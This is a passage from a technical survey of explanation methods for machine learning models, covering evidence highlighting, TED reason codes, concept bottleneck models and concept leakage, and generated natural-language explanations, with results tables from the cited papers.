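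*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) compares supervised and unsupervised highlighting, using basic models trained without reinforcement learning. The model reads the whole document with BERT, a language model often adapted for classification. It scores each sentence as evidence and combines these scores with its prediction of the label. The supervised version adds a loss for each sentence to the loss for the label, while the unsupervised version learns only from the label. The table gives F1 against human highlights, as a percentage. The last column shows the best unsupervised result with added objectives that need no human highlights, such as rewarding selections that preserve the model's prediction.

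| Dataset | Human highlights | Labels only | Labels and best added objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 93.9 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| MultiRC | 78.3 | 34.8 | 38.1 |
| Film reviews | 73.8 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

The gaps are large, but they probably overstate the difference between the two approaches. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that their design handicaps the unsupervised version. Because BERT reads all the sentences together, information spreads among them, which makes them look equally important. On film reviews, the added objectives cut the gap from about 24 points to 9.

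F1 also favours the supervised model because the annotators of the test data followed much the same instructions as those of the training data, so the model has learned their habits as well as their judgements. In the film sentence, an unsupervised selector might keep only "superb", which is enough to predict the label. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 1/4, for an F1 of 0.40. The model in the table scored 0.57 even though it highlighted "thin", which is evidence for the opposite label.

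This objection is weaker for FEVER and MultiRC. Atanasova and colleagues point out that human highlights in such tasks mark the information needed to answer. A model that highlights other sentences may have found the evidence elsewhere in the document, or it may have answered without finding it.

Even an F1 of 93.9 does not show that the model relied on what it highlighted. On FEVER, the supervised model kept its original label 85.1% of the time when given only the sentences it had highlighted, and equally often when given only the other sentences. Some documents contain the evidence more than once, which would explain part of this. But the model also scored 75.6 for its labels when given the claim without any document, compared with 89.3 for the full input. It could often predict whether a claim was true from its wording alone, and it still highlighted the sentences that a person would cite.

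### What human judges preferred

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people to compare highlights directly. They trained two networks on 1,800 film reviews, each representing a review as a weighted sum of its sentences. The unsupervised network uses ordinary attention and learns the weights from the labels. The other uses supervised attention, in which a sentence's weight is the predicted probability that an annotator would highlight it. The network learns these probabilities from human highlights.

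Crowd workers saw a review's label and two copies of the review, each with one network's three top-weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or rated the two copies equal. The test covered 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, and at least two reliable workers had to agree on each.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
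|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised attention and unsupervised attention | 43.47% | 20.48% | 36.14% |
| Unsupervised attention and random sentences | 57.23% | 15.66% | 27.12% |

The judges never saw an annotator's highlight, so a network was not penalized for choosing a different sentence that was just as good. Under this fairer test, supervised attention still won about twice as often as it lost. But the unsupervised highlights were at least as good in more than half of the reviews, which a gap in F1 does not show. The examples suggest why the unsupervised highlights sometimes lost. For one positive review, unsupervised attention put most weight on a sentence about the limits New York society places on a character, while supervised attention chose "the performances are absolutely breathtaking."

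The judges were still assessing only plausibility, since they could not know which sentences had led the network to its label. Strout and colleagues noticed that, in reviews both networks got wrong, supervised attention tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while unsupervised attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. They had too few cases to be sure, but if the pattern holds, supervised highlights would make mistakes harder for a reader to spot.

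### Selecting first, then predicting

A network with supervised attention can still use the sentences it doesn't highlight, because they keep some weight in the sum. Jain and colleagues prevent this without reinforcement learning. They train an ordinary classifier on the full text and score each word by attention or by gradients. They then keep the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed share of the text, and train a new classifier on those words alone. The new classifier can't use any other words, so the highlight is faithful to it even if the scores explained the original classifier poorly. On film reviews, the new classifier scored 0.94 with 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for the full text.

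Human highlights can help train the selector. Jain and colleagues train a separate selector to reproduce the high-scoring words, and can add the per-word loss for any texts that people have annotated. In one of their ERASER models, DeYoung and colleagues train the selector entirely on human highlights. The model reaches an F1 of 0.81 on FEVER, 0.41 on MultiRC and 0.15 on film reviews. The film review score may be so low because the model selects whole sentences, while the annotators marked phrases.

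The guarantee covers the classifier but not the selector. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why it selected a particular passage. Human highlights do not solve this, and in some datasets their placement can reveal the label. In e-SNLI, for example, neutral pairs never have highlights in the premise. A selector that has learned this rule must predict whether a pair is neutral before it can highlight anything, and the classifier can infer that prediction from the position of the highlighted words.

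Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could give the correct label after reading only the highlighted text. Three people judged each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions. The selectors had learned from task labels alone. The table shows how often the majority was right when the selectors highlighted a single continuous passage, and when they read human highlights, which could be in several pieces.

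| Source of the highlight | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 87% |
| Jain and colleagues | 92% | 69% |
| Lei and colleagues | 88% | 57% |
| Random passage | 84% | 65% |

Opinions appear throughout a film review, so even a random passage is usually enough to predict the label. MultiRC questions, however, depend on particular sentences, and on that dataset the unsupervised selectors did little or no better than random selection. This supports the view that low F1 on MultiRC reflects missing evidence and not just a different style of highlighting. Weak classifiers may be part of the cause, since they scored only 0.68 on this dataset even with the full text and could not point to answers they had failed to find.

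### Using fewer human highlights

Some methods combine the two kinds of training. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, start from an unsupervised selector of sentences but replace the penalty on length. They choose a target share π, such as 0.2, and penalise the selector for departing from it. If p is the probability of keeping a sentence, the penalty for that sentence is

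p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

With π at 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is zero when p is 0.2, about 1.15 when p is 0.9 and about 0.18 when p is 0.01. The large penalty for keeping a sentence leads the selector to keep only those that help to predict the label. There is also a small penalty for dropping a sentence, which discourages the selector from dropping everything. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, this selector kept 22% of the sentences on average, while one with a conventional length penalty kept only 4%.

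Paranjape and colleagues then gave the selector human highlights for a quarter of the training examples and replaced the length penalty with a loss on those highlights. F1 rose from 42.7 to 63.9 on FEVER and from 24.9 to 54.0 on MultiRC, but only from 27.5 to 28.2 on film reviews. Adding more highlights improved label accuracy by progressively less. The gain on FEVER may not be reliable. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) reran the method for *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, scoring whole sentences, and got 38.9 on FEVER without human highlights and 38.4 with them. They found a large gain on MultiRC, from 23.1 to 52.7.

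Yeo and colleagues use human highlights for only a tenth of the examples, and they use them to train a second model rather than the selector. This second model, which was already trained on natural language inference, compares each sentence with the claim. A highlighted sentence becomes an example of entailment if the claim is supported and of contradiction if the claim is false. Sentences without highlights become neutral examples. The second model then labels the sentences in the rest of the training data, and the selector trains on every sentence whose relation to the claim fits the correct label. The table shows F1 for whole sentences.

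| Dataset | No human highlights (Paranjape and colleagues' method) | 10% of highlights, through the entailment model | All highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 38.9 | 80.1 | 83.4 |
| MultiRC | 23.1 | 56.4 | 64.1 |
| BoolQ | 10.3 | 29.6 | 76.0 |

On FEVER, supervision from the entailment model works almost as well as full annotation, plausibly because checking a claim against one sentence is almost the same task as natural language inference. It works much less well on BoolQ, where annotators sometimes marked six sentences in a row. Many of those sentences have no clear connection to the question when read alone, so the entailment model labels them neutral. The selector ended up marking only a fifth as many sentences as the annotators did.

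Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the selectors would pick an irrelevant sentence that resembled the claim, which they placed before each FEVER document. For a claim about a musician who played the banjo, the sentence was about a different person who played the mandolin. The selector trained on all the human highlights picked the distractor 54.6% of the time, and the one trained through the entailment model picked it 32.3% of the time. Paranjape and colleagues' selector, trained with a quarter of the highlights, picked it every time. Learning from human highlights seems to have partly taught the supervised selector to pick sentences worded like the claim, which usually contain the evidence.

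### Highlights from large language models

Large language models can highlight evidence without training on highlights, although the task does not suit them perfectly. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) notes that they write text, whereas highlighting requires a decision about every word of the input. To produce training data, that project asked 15 openly available models to mark the passages that support a given statement.

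*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) used 186 fact-checking examples, each with highlights from two people. Some models agreed with human highlights more closely than the two people agreed with each other. One of its analyses scores a model against each person's highlights and keeps the higher score, which favors the model but is sensible if both people's highlights are acceptable. Once models agree with people this well, F1 against a single annotator is not much help in judging which model is better.

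How well a language model's highlights agree with people's depends on the task. *LIME-LLM* (2026) compared the two on sets of 30 examples each. F1 was 0.88 for finding the error in ungrammatical sentences but 0.66 for film reviews, where the model marked more than people did (recall 0.77, precision 0.58). The paper also used these examples to choose the prompt, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

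Such highlights show what supports a label, whichever system predicted it. *Learning to Explain* ties its highlights more closely to a particular classifier. It leaves a BERT classifier unchanged and trains a very small network to predict human-like highlights from BERT's attention. For each word, the network receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer that measure how strongly the word and BERT's classification marker attend to each other. People highlighted the training examples for hate speech, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, highlighted those for film reviews and grammar.

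To test whether the skill transfers, *Learning to Explain* trained the network on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, using human highlights. It compared the network with thirteen baselines, including LIME, gradient methods and random selection.

| Test task | Trained on highlights from the other tasks | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 |
| Grammar | 0.468 | 0.356 |
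| Film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 |

The network had no highlights from the test task to imitate, so this comparison is fairer than most. Some of the network's advantage may still come from general habits of highlighting, such as how many words people usually mark. *Learning to Explain* judges the highlights only by their agreement with people, on the grounds that deleting words creates unnatural inputs and makes tests of faithfulness unreliable. It also trained and tested the network only on inputs that BERT had classified correctly, so the scores do not cover BERT's mistakes.

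## Choosing from a fixed list of reasons or concepts

A reason code can refer to something that a highlight cannot mark, such as a loan officer's distrust of an application. Choosing from a list also turns explanation into classification, so standard algorithms can learn it and researchers can score each explanation as right or wrong.

### Merging labels and reasons

Hind and colleagues base their case for TED on the needs of the audience. They want an explanation to justify the decision, be simple enough for its reader to follow and use the terms of the reader's field. An explanation that meets these requirements for an engineer may not meet them for an applicant or a regulator. They know of no formal definition of a valid explanation outside mathematics, and conclude that no method can produce a meaningful explanation without information about its reader. Target explanations provide that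 information. They compare the process to training a new loan officer, whose supervisor goes through example applications and gives the correct decision and the reason for each. However, an officer could learn which reasons to give without basing decisions on them.

The simplest version of TED merges each pair of label and reason into one class, trains an ordinary classifier on these classes, and splits each predicted class back into a label and a reason. Hind and colleagues illustrate it with eight cancer patients.

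| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Merged class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

The classifier now has five classes to learn instead of three. If it predicts A2 for a new patient, the output is treatment A with reason 2. The probability of a merged class is p(y, e | x), so minimising the negative logarithm of that probability minimises the basic objective for explanation training. The classifier also can't pair a treatment with a reason that never accompanied it in the training data.

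However, merging can make the classifier choose the less likely treatment. If it gives A1 and A2 a probability of 0.3 each and B3 a probability of 0.4, treatment A is more likely overall, at 0.6, but the output is treatment B because B3 is the most likely class. The classifier also has no information that A1 and A2 share a treatment. Hind and colleagues suggest that hierarchical algorithms could use the fact that they do.

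### Two tests with rule-made reasons

Hind and colleagues had no dataset with expert reasons, so they wrote rules to generate them. In tic-tac-toe, the label is the best move and the reason is the first rule that applies: win, block the opponent, threaten to win, or take an empty square. Pairing the nine squares with the four reasons gives 36 classes. They trained a small neural network on 90% of the 4,520 possible unfinished boards.

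The loan data came from about 10,000 real applications for home equity credit and recorded whether each borrower fell seriously behind on payments. A rule-learning algorithm found two rules for identifying good borrowers, each with three conditions. Six further reasons, for bad borrowers, specify which conditions failed.

| Task | Label accuracy, trained on labels only | Label accuracy, trained on labels and reasons | Reason accuracy |
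|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loan repayment | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The gains in label accuracy are small. In tic-tac-toe, the test set has about 452 boards, so the improvement amounts to four of them.

The loan figures need more caution. The two rules matched borrowers' actual repayment only 72% of the time. TED needs labels and reasons to agree, so Hind and colleagues changed the label wherever it conflicted with the rules, which must have affected more than a quarter of the applications. The 99.6% accuracy therefore measures how well the classifier recovered the rules, not how well it predicted repayment. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may be artificially high. Still, the experiments show that a classifier can learn reasons that follow simple logic and predict labels as accurately as before.

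### Missing and inconsistent reasons

Loan officers would be less consistent than rules, and they might not explain every decision. In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) simulated both problems with the loan data and with records of 9,999 employees, some of them at risk of leaving their company. One of the researchers, an experienced manager, wrote the rules for the employee data. A reason such as "promotion lag" can mean a different number of months in each part of the company, so it is more informative than a list of input values.

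To simulate disagreement, the researchers let the cutoffs in the rules vary. If t is the usual cutoff for high debt and x is an applicant's debt, the probability that an officer does not call the debt high is

p = g((t − x) / (τσ))

where g is the logistic function, σ is the standard deviation of debt among applicants and τ sets the amount of disagreement. Suppose the cutoff is 60% of the applicant's credit limit, σ is 30 and τ is 0.3. At a debt of 24%, 98% of officers would agree that it isn't high. At 51% the figure falls to 73%, and at 60% they would be evenly split. As disagreement grew, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, stayed close to the accuracy of an "oracle" that knew the original rules. Most of its errors therefore came from the unpredictability of the reasons themselves.

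The random forest also kept its accuracy near 100% on the loan data when the list grew to more than 30 reasons. Two of the four classifiers in the study became unstable with long lists, and their average reason accuracy sometimes dropped to 50%. TED can run with any classifier, but its accuracy depends a good deal on which one is used.

To fill in missing reasons, the researchers trained a model on the examples that had reasons, to predict the reason from the input and the label. They then trained TED on all the examples. With reasons for only 10% of the training data, accuracy fell slightly for every classifier except one of the unstable ones. This would greatly reduce the number of reasons people have to supply, but the researchers suspect that the result depends on their rules being logically simple. They also removed reasons at random, whereas real officers would probably leave out the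 ones that are hardest to state.

### Learning reasons from similar cases

*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) tries two alternatives to merged classes on data that was not generated by a rule. The data consists of photographs of skin lesions with three possible diagnoses. A person without medical training sorted the photographs for each diagnosis into groups of similar-looking images, 47 groups in all. Each image's group serves as its explanation.

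One alternative is a multi-task network, with shared layers and separate outputs for the diagnosis and the group. The other finds the training images most similar to a new one and combines their diagnoses and groups. Similarity here is the cosine similarity s between the lists of numbers, or embeddings, that a network computes for two images. The network learns these embeddings from pairs of images, with the loss

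1 − s, if the images share a group

max(s − 0.75, 0), if they have different diagnoses

Two images with a similarity of 0.9 thus add 0.10 to the loss if they belong to the same group and 0.15 if their diagnoses differ.

| Method | Diagnosis accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on diagnoses only | 70.5% | none |
| Network trained on groups only | 66.3% | 41.1% |
| Multi-task network, best setting for groups | 65.4% | 44.7% |
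| Multi-task network, best setting for diagnoses | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Similar images, best setting for diagnoses | 73.3% | 33.7% |

The best group accuracy is far better than guessing among 47 groups, but less than half of what TED achieved with reasons generated by rules. This gap suggests that explanations are much harder to predict when they depend on a person's visual judgment rather than a few conditions. The method that was best at diagnosis was also among the worst at choosing groups, possibly because its loss ignores pairs with the same diagnosis but different groups, so it doesn't push those groups apart.

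The same paper predicts how pleasant a molecule smells, using ratings such as "musky" and "burnt" as the explanation. The best similarity method assigned 65% of the test molecules to the correct level of pleasantness out of three, compared with 52% for a random forest trained without the ratings. But that difference is only nine of the 69 test molecules, and the 65% is the best result from many settings.

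### Learning from fraud analysts

JOEL, a system for detecting payment fraud, is closer to practical use. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues trained it on a private dataset of 9.3 million online payments. The network predicts which of twelve concepts, such as "Suspicious Email" and "Good customer history", apply to a payment, and then predicts fraud from its concept layer. Several concepts can apply at once.

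Balayan and colleagues could not label millions of payments by hand, so they used the rules of an older fraud-detection system to label them. They linked each rule to one or more concepts, with about 300 links in all, and had specialists check the links. For example, a customer who tried several cards in a week triggers a rule linked to "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment". Three fraud analysts then labeled 1,561 payments by hand. The researchers trained the network further on 1,000 of these and tested it on the other 561.

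AUC is the probability that a payment with a given concept scores higher than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The network's mean AUC was 0.845 on labels made by the rules but only 0.539 on the analysts' labels, which suggests that it had learned what triggers the old rules rather than what analysts find suspicious. Training on the analysts' labels raised the latter mean to 0.613. Nearly half of that gain came from one concept, "Suspicious Items", which rose from 0.291 to 0.712. Four of the twelve concepts got worse, including "Suspicious Customer", which fell from 0.462 to 0.364.

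Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently, and suggest keeping only feedback that several analysts agree on. The analysts were also often wrong, with accuracies between 0.597 and 0.636 in a small preliminary test. A thousand expert labels improved the explanations but left them fairly unreliable.

### Concept bottleneck models

JOEL is an example of a concept bottleneck because its answer depends on the concepts it predicts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied such networks systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network, g, predicts concepts from the input x. A second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). In TED, by contrast, the reason is only an output, and changing it would not change the label.

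Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. Write c for the correct concepts, L_Y for the loss on the answer and L_C for the loss on the concepts, summed over all of them. Joint training minimises

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

where λ sets the importance of the concepts. Sequential training has two steps. It first finds the g that minimises L_C(g(x), c), then keeps g fixed and finds the f that minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Independent training learns g in the same way but trains f on the correct concepts, with the loss L_Y(f(c), y). At test time f nevertheless receives g's predictions, mistakes included.

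The first test task is grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. The second is identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing color. The X-ray errors in the table are root mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray grading error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
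| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. The last figure in the table comes from using a simple linear model to read the concepts out of a standard network after training. This method made almost three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck, so training on the relevant concepts helps if they are known in advance.

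Concepts can help much more when they fully determine the answer. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues had networks check pictures of completed Sudoku boards. The concepts were the 27 conditions for a valid board, one for each row, column and block. The networks had to reach 99% accuracy on the boards they judged and could pass the rest to a person. With clear images, a concept bottleneck model judged 79.8% of the boards itself, compared with 2.6% for a standard network.

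### Correcting a concept

A user can also change a concept and have the network predict again. If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to "absent" and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones. Replacing two per X-ray reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

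How much correcting the concepts helps depends on how the model was trained. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were corrected, because f had been trained on correct concepts. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts made the X-ray grades slightly less accurate, because the network no longer used its concept values in the way their names suggest.

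The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. To clean up inconsistent annotations, they gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote. If most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. A "correction" therefore gives the network the typical features of the species to be identified, which is more than a person could see in a single photograph.

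### Concept leakage

A predicted concept is usually a number, not a yes or no, and this gives the network room to pass on other information. Suppose it scores "has a red wing" at 0.91 for one red-winged species and 0.97 for another. A reader sees the same concept in both cases, but f can tell the species apart by the difference. Researchers call this concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it as

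I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the network's representation of a concept, C is the concept's correct value, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs when the representation contains more information about the answer than the concept's correct value does. A representation can also leak information about other concepts.

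Accurate concepts do not rule this out. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), cited by Espinosa Zarlenga, examined which parts of an image affect each concept score and found that an accurate concept predictor may rely on features unrelated to the concept. The 2021 paper also notes that results depend heavily on λ. For birds it used 0.01, as Koh and colleagues did, a value that does little to keep unrelated information out of the concept scores.

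One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to f. Both 0.91 and 0.97 would become 1, so f would receive the same input for the two species unless another concept distinguished them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this design and warns that leakage may be worse in models that represent each concept by a list of numbers.

Researchers can also test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces a model's predicted concepts with the correct ones. If f uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should stay the same or rise, so a fall is a sign of leakage. Another test shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance. The paper's own model, which accounts for dependencies between concepts, passed both tests, but a popular model trained without human concept labels leaked strongly.

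Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, though most researchers treat it as a fault. With only 22 concepts for the bird task, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 extra, unnamed values alongside the concepts identified 73.3%. Models with such extra values often stop responding properly to corrections, but Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a loss on the answers the model gives when all its concepts are correct. The two models were about equally good at predicting the concepts and gave most weight to nearly the same ones.

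This is a good argument for using the extra values, but it doesn't make them part of the explanation. Someone reading the more accurate model's explanation sees 22 concepts and can't see what the other 500 values contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain the answer either if its list lacks the necessary concepts. Both points seem right, provided the reader knows the explanation is partial.

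### Concepts without human labels

Skirzyński and colleagues call the cost of concept labels the main barrier to using these models, and many researchers now have other models supply the labels. A language model first lists useful concepts for each class. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the language model proposed an average of 26 concepts for each of 100 image classes. Filters then removed concepts that were too long, too close to the name of a class or nearly identical to another concept, which left about 17 per class. A second model then scores every image for every concept. This is often CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. These model-generated scores still serve as target explanations.

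Concepts can also come from inside a trained network. An unsupervised method looks for recurring patterns in the activations and names them afterward, so nobody can choose the list in advance. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) combines this with supervision. It takes concepts from explanations of a model's internal workings, names them and collects about 1,000 labels for each. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the number of concepts rather than the size of the dataset.

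Such lists greatly extend coverage, but their quality varies. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared task-specific lists written by a language model with existing general lists. The general lists gave 2.3 to 2.9 points higher accuracy with each of four image models, which the paper attributes to spurious associations in the generated concepts. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ChatGPT labelled each species in the bird data using the experts' list. The resulting model reached 68.5% accuracy, 5.8% lower than one trained on expert labels. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating language models' labels as certain.

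Accuracy on the final answer can hide worse problems. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were all given the same expert list of concepts. The table compares a standard bottleneck model, trained on human or exact labels, with a "label-free" model trained on CLIP scores. The tasks are to find a red pill-shaped object in a computer-generated scene, to predict the recorded gender of a celebrity from a photograph, and to identify birds. The two models also differ in their training methods and, on the first two tasks, in the network that processes the images, so the labels may not explain all of the differences in their results. Leakage runs from 0 to 1.

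| Task | Source of concept labels | Answer F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object scenes | Human or exact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Object scenes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Celebrities | Human or exact | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Human or exact | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The label-free model's answers are almost as good, and better for celebrities, but its concepts are much worse. A user who relied on the concepts would often be misled, and reading only the answers would never reveal the problem. An ordinary AUC below 0.5 would be worse than guessing, so the differences between the AUCs here are probably more informative than their values. The choice of labeling model probably matters too. Grounding DINO, which locates objects in images, agreed with the experts' bird labels much more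 closely than CLIP did, and a third model trained on its labels reached a concept AUC of 0.79 on birds. Debole and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, and today's models may well label images better.

### When corrections do harm

Bad concepts also make a model harder to correct. Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two types of fictional robot using a known rule about body parts, so they knew which concepts mattered. They trained bottleneck models on five lists of concepts. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after replacing its value for every concept with the correct one. A standard network reached 88% accuracy.

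| List of concepts | Source of labels | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | Exact | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would find in a sample | Exact | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concepts an annotator would find in a sample | CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | Automated | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | Automated | 74.2% | 68.4% |

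With automated labels, giving the models correct information made them less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the models' own scores to yes or no and gave them back as corrections. Rounding changed none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact scores, which any correction replaced with a yes or no.

Automating the corrections can make them less useful. On the lists with exact labels, a language model and a simulated expert were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

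### What a fixed list cannot express

Unlike free text, a fixed list lets anyone learn in advance every reason the model could give for rejecting a loan, which Hind and colleagues count as a benefit for auditors. But the model has to choose a listed reason even when none fits.

Corrections also cannot add a concept that is missing from the list. In the second list of the robot experiment, the concepts for feet covered only the six shapes in the training sample, while the test robots had ten different foot shapes. If a robot's foot shape is not on the list, every foot concept is correctly marked "absent", and the model cannot tell whether the feet are pointed or flat. With all its concepts correct, the model identified 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the robots whose foot shapes were on the list.

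Adding reasons to the list can fill some gaps, but the list grows quickly when reasons can be combined. If a loan application can fail on five conditions, there are 31 combinations of failures, and a model that gives one reason code per decision needs a separate code for each. Predicting the five conditions as separate concepts avoids this. Longer lists are also more likely to contain duplicates. Hind and colleagues give the example of "insufficient salary" and "salary too low", which a classifier would treat as different reasons.

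Other information doesn't fit into a list. An applicant given the reason "insufficient salary" doesn't learn how much more she would need to earn. A bottleneck model can show that "has a red wing" raised the score for a species, but not why.

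## Learning to write explanations in sentences

A model that writes sentences can supply the details that a fixed list leaves out, but it can also be wrong in more ways.

### Writing one word at a time

If e₁ to eₙ are the words of the target explanation, the word-by-word loss introduced earlier is

L_explanation = −Σ log p(e_t | x, e₁, …, e_{t−1})

During training, the generator predicts each word of an explanation from the sentence pair and the annotator's earlier words, even if it would have produced different ones. For example, to learn the fifth word of "Holds a stick implies using hands", it receives the sentence pair and "Holds a stick implies", and training raises the probability of "using". At test time it has no annotator's explanation, so it uses its own earlier words instead and adds one word at a time until it produces an end marker. One poor word can therefore lead to errors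 in the rest of the sentence.

Because the loss is a sum over words, a mistake that ruins an explanation may add very little to the loss. In one of Camburu and colleagues' examples, firefighters come out of a subway station. A model wrote that "three firemen are putting out of a subway station". Only one word is wrong, but the explanation scored zero.

The generators of 2018 also wrote poorly. The ones trained on e-SNLI had a vocabulary of about 12,000 words, because Camburu and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than 15 times with a marker for unknown words. Newer generators build rare words from fragments. They also start from a language model that can already write, so explanation training mostly has to teach them what an explanation for the task looks like.

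### Three arrangements

The order in which a model produces its label and its explanation limits what each can depend on. In predict-then-explain models, a classifier computes the label y from the input x, and a second model then generates the explanation e from x and y. The explanation can't affect the label because the label is computed first. The probability of the whole output is p(y | x) × p(e | x, y).

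In explain-then-predict models, a generator first writes an explanation e from the input x, and a second network then predicts the label y. If the second network receives only the explanation, the joint probability of the explanation and label is p(e | x) × p(y | e), and the network can't use any information the explanation leaves out. If it also receives the input, the second factor becomes p(y | x, e), and the network can predict the label without using the explanation.

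In the third arrangement, a single generator writes the label and the explanation as one text. Each word can depend on the input and the words before it, so the label can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first.

| Arrangement | What the explanation can use | What the label can use |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | Input and label | Input |
| Explain, then predict from the explanation alone | Input | Explanation |
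| Explain, then predict from both | Input | Input and explanation |
| One sequence, label first | Input and label | Input |
| One sequence, explanation first | Input | Input and explanation |

The table describes a model at test time. During training, explanations can affect labels even when the model produces the label first, because the two usually share part of the network and the explanation loss changes that part.

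### Explaining bird photographs

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early predict-then-explain system for images. It uses the collection of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues later used for concept bottlenecks. An image classifier with 84% accuracy passes the image features and its predicted species to a generator, which completes a sentence such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because".

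The target sentences came from people who had described the birds without trying to explain their species. "This is a white bird with grey wings" is a good description, but it fits several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward to the word-by-word loss:

L = L_words − λ × (average reward)

The reward for a generated sentence is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the correct species given only that sentence. Mentioning a red eye, for example, helps tell a western grebe from a Laysan albatross, so it raises the reward. The reward applies to whole sentences, so training has to sample sentences and use reinforcement learning, as Lei and colleagues did for highlights. The classifier was fairly weak. It identified the species from human-written sentences it hadn't been trained on only 22% of the time, though random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

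Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system wrote for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system averaged 2.78. A version that was given only the species name, and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species, came second at 2.92. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so the full system's advantage is small.

The species name strongly affected the text. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow labeled as a painted bunting, a very colorful bird, the text mentioned colors that were not in the photograph. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), addresses such errors by adding a second model, a critic, that checks whether the attributes in a sentence appear in the image.

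Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection", which explains how a network reached its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know computer vision. The critic compares the sentence with the photograph, not with the classifier's computation.

### The e-SNLI models

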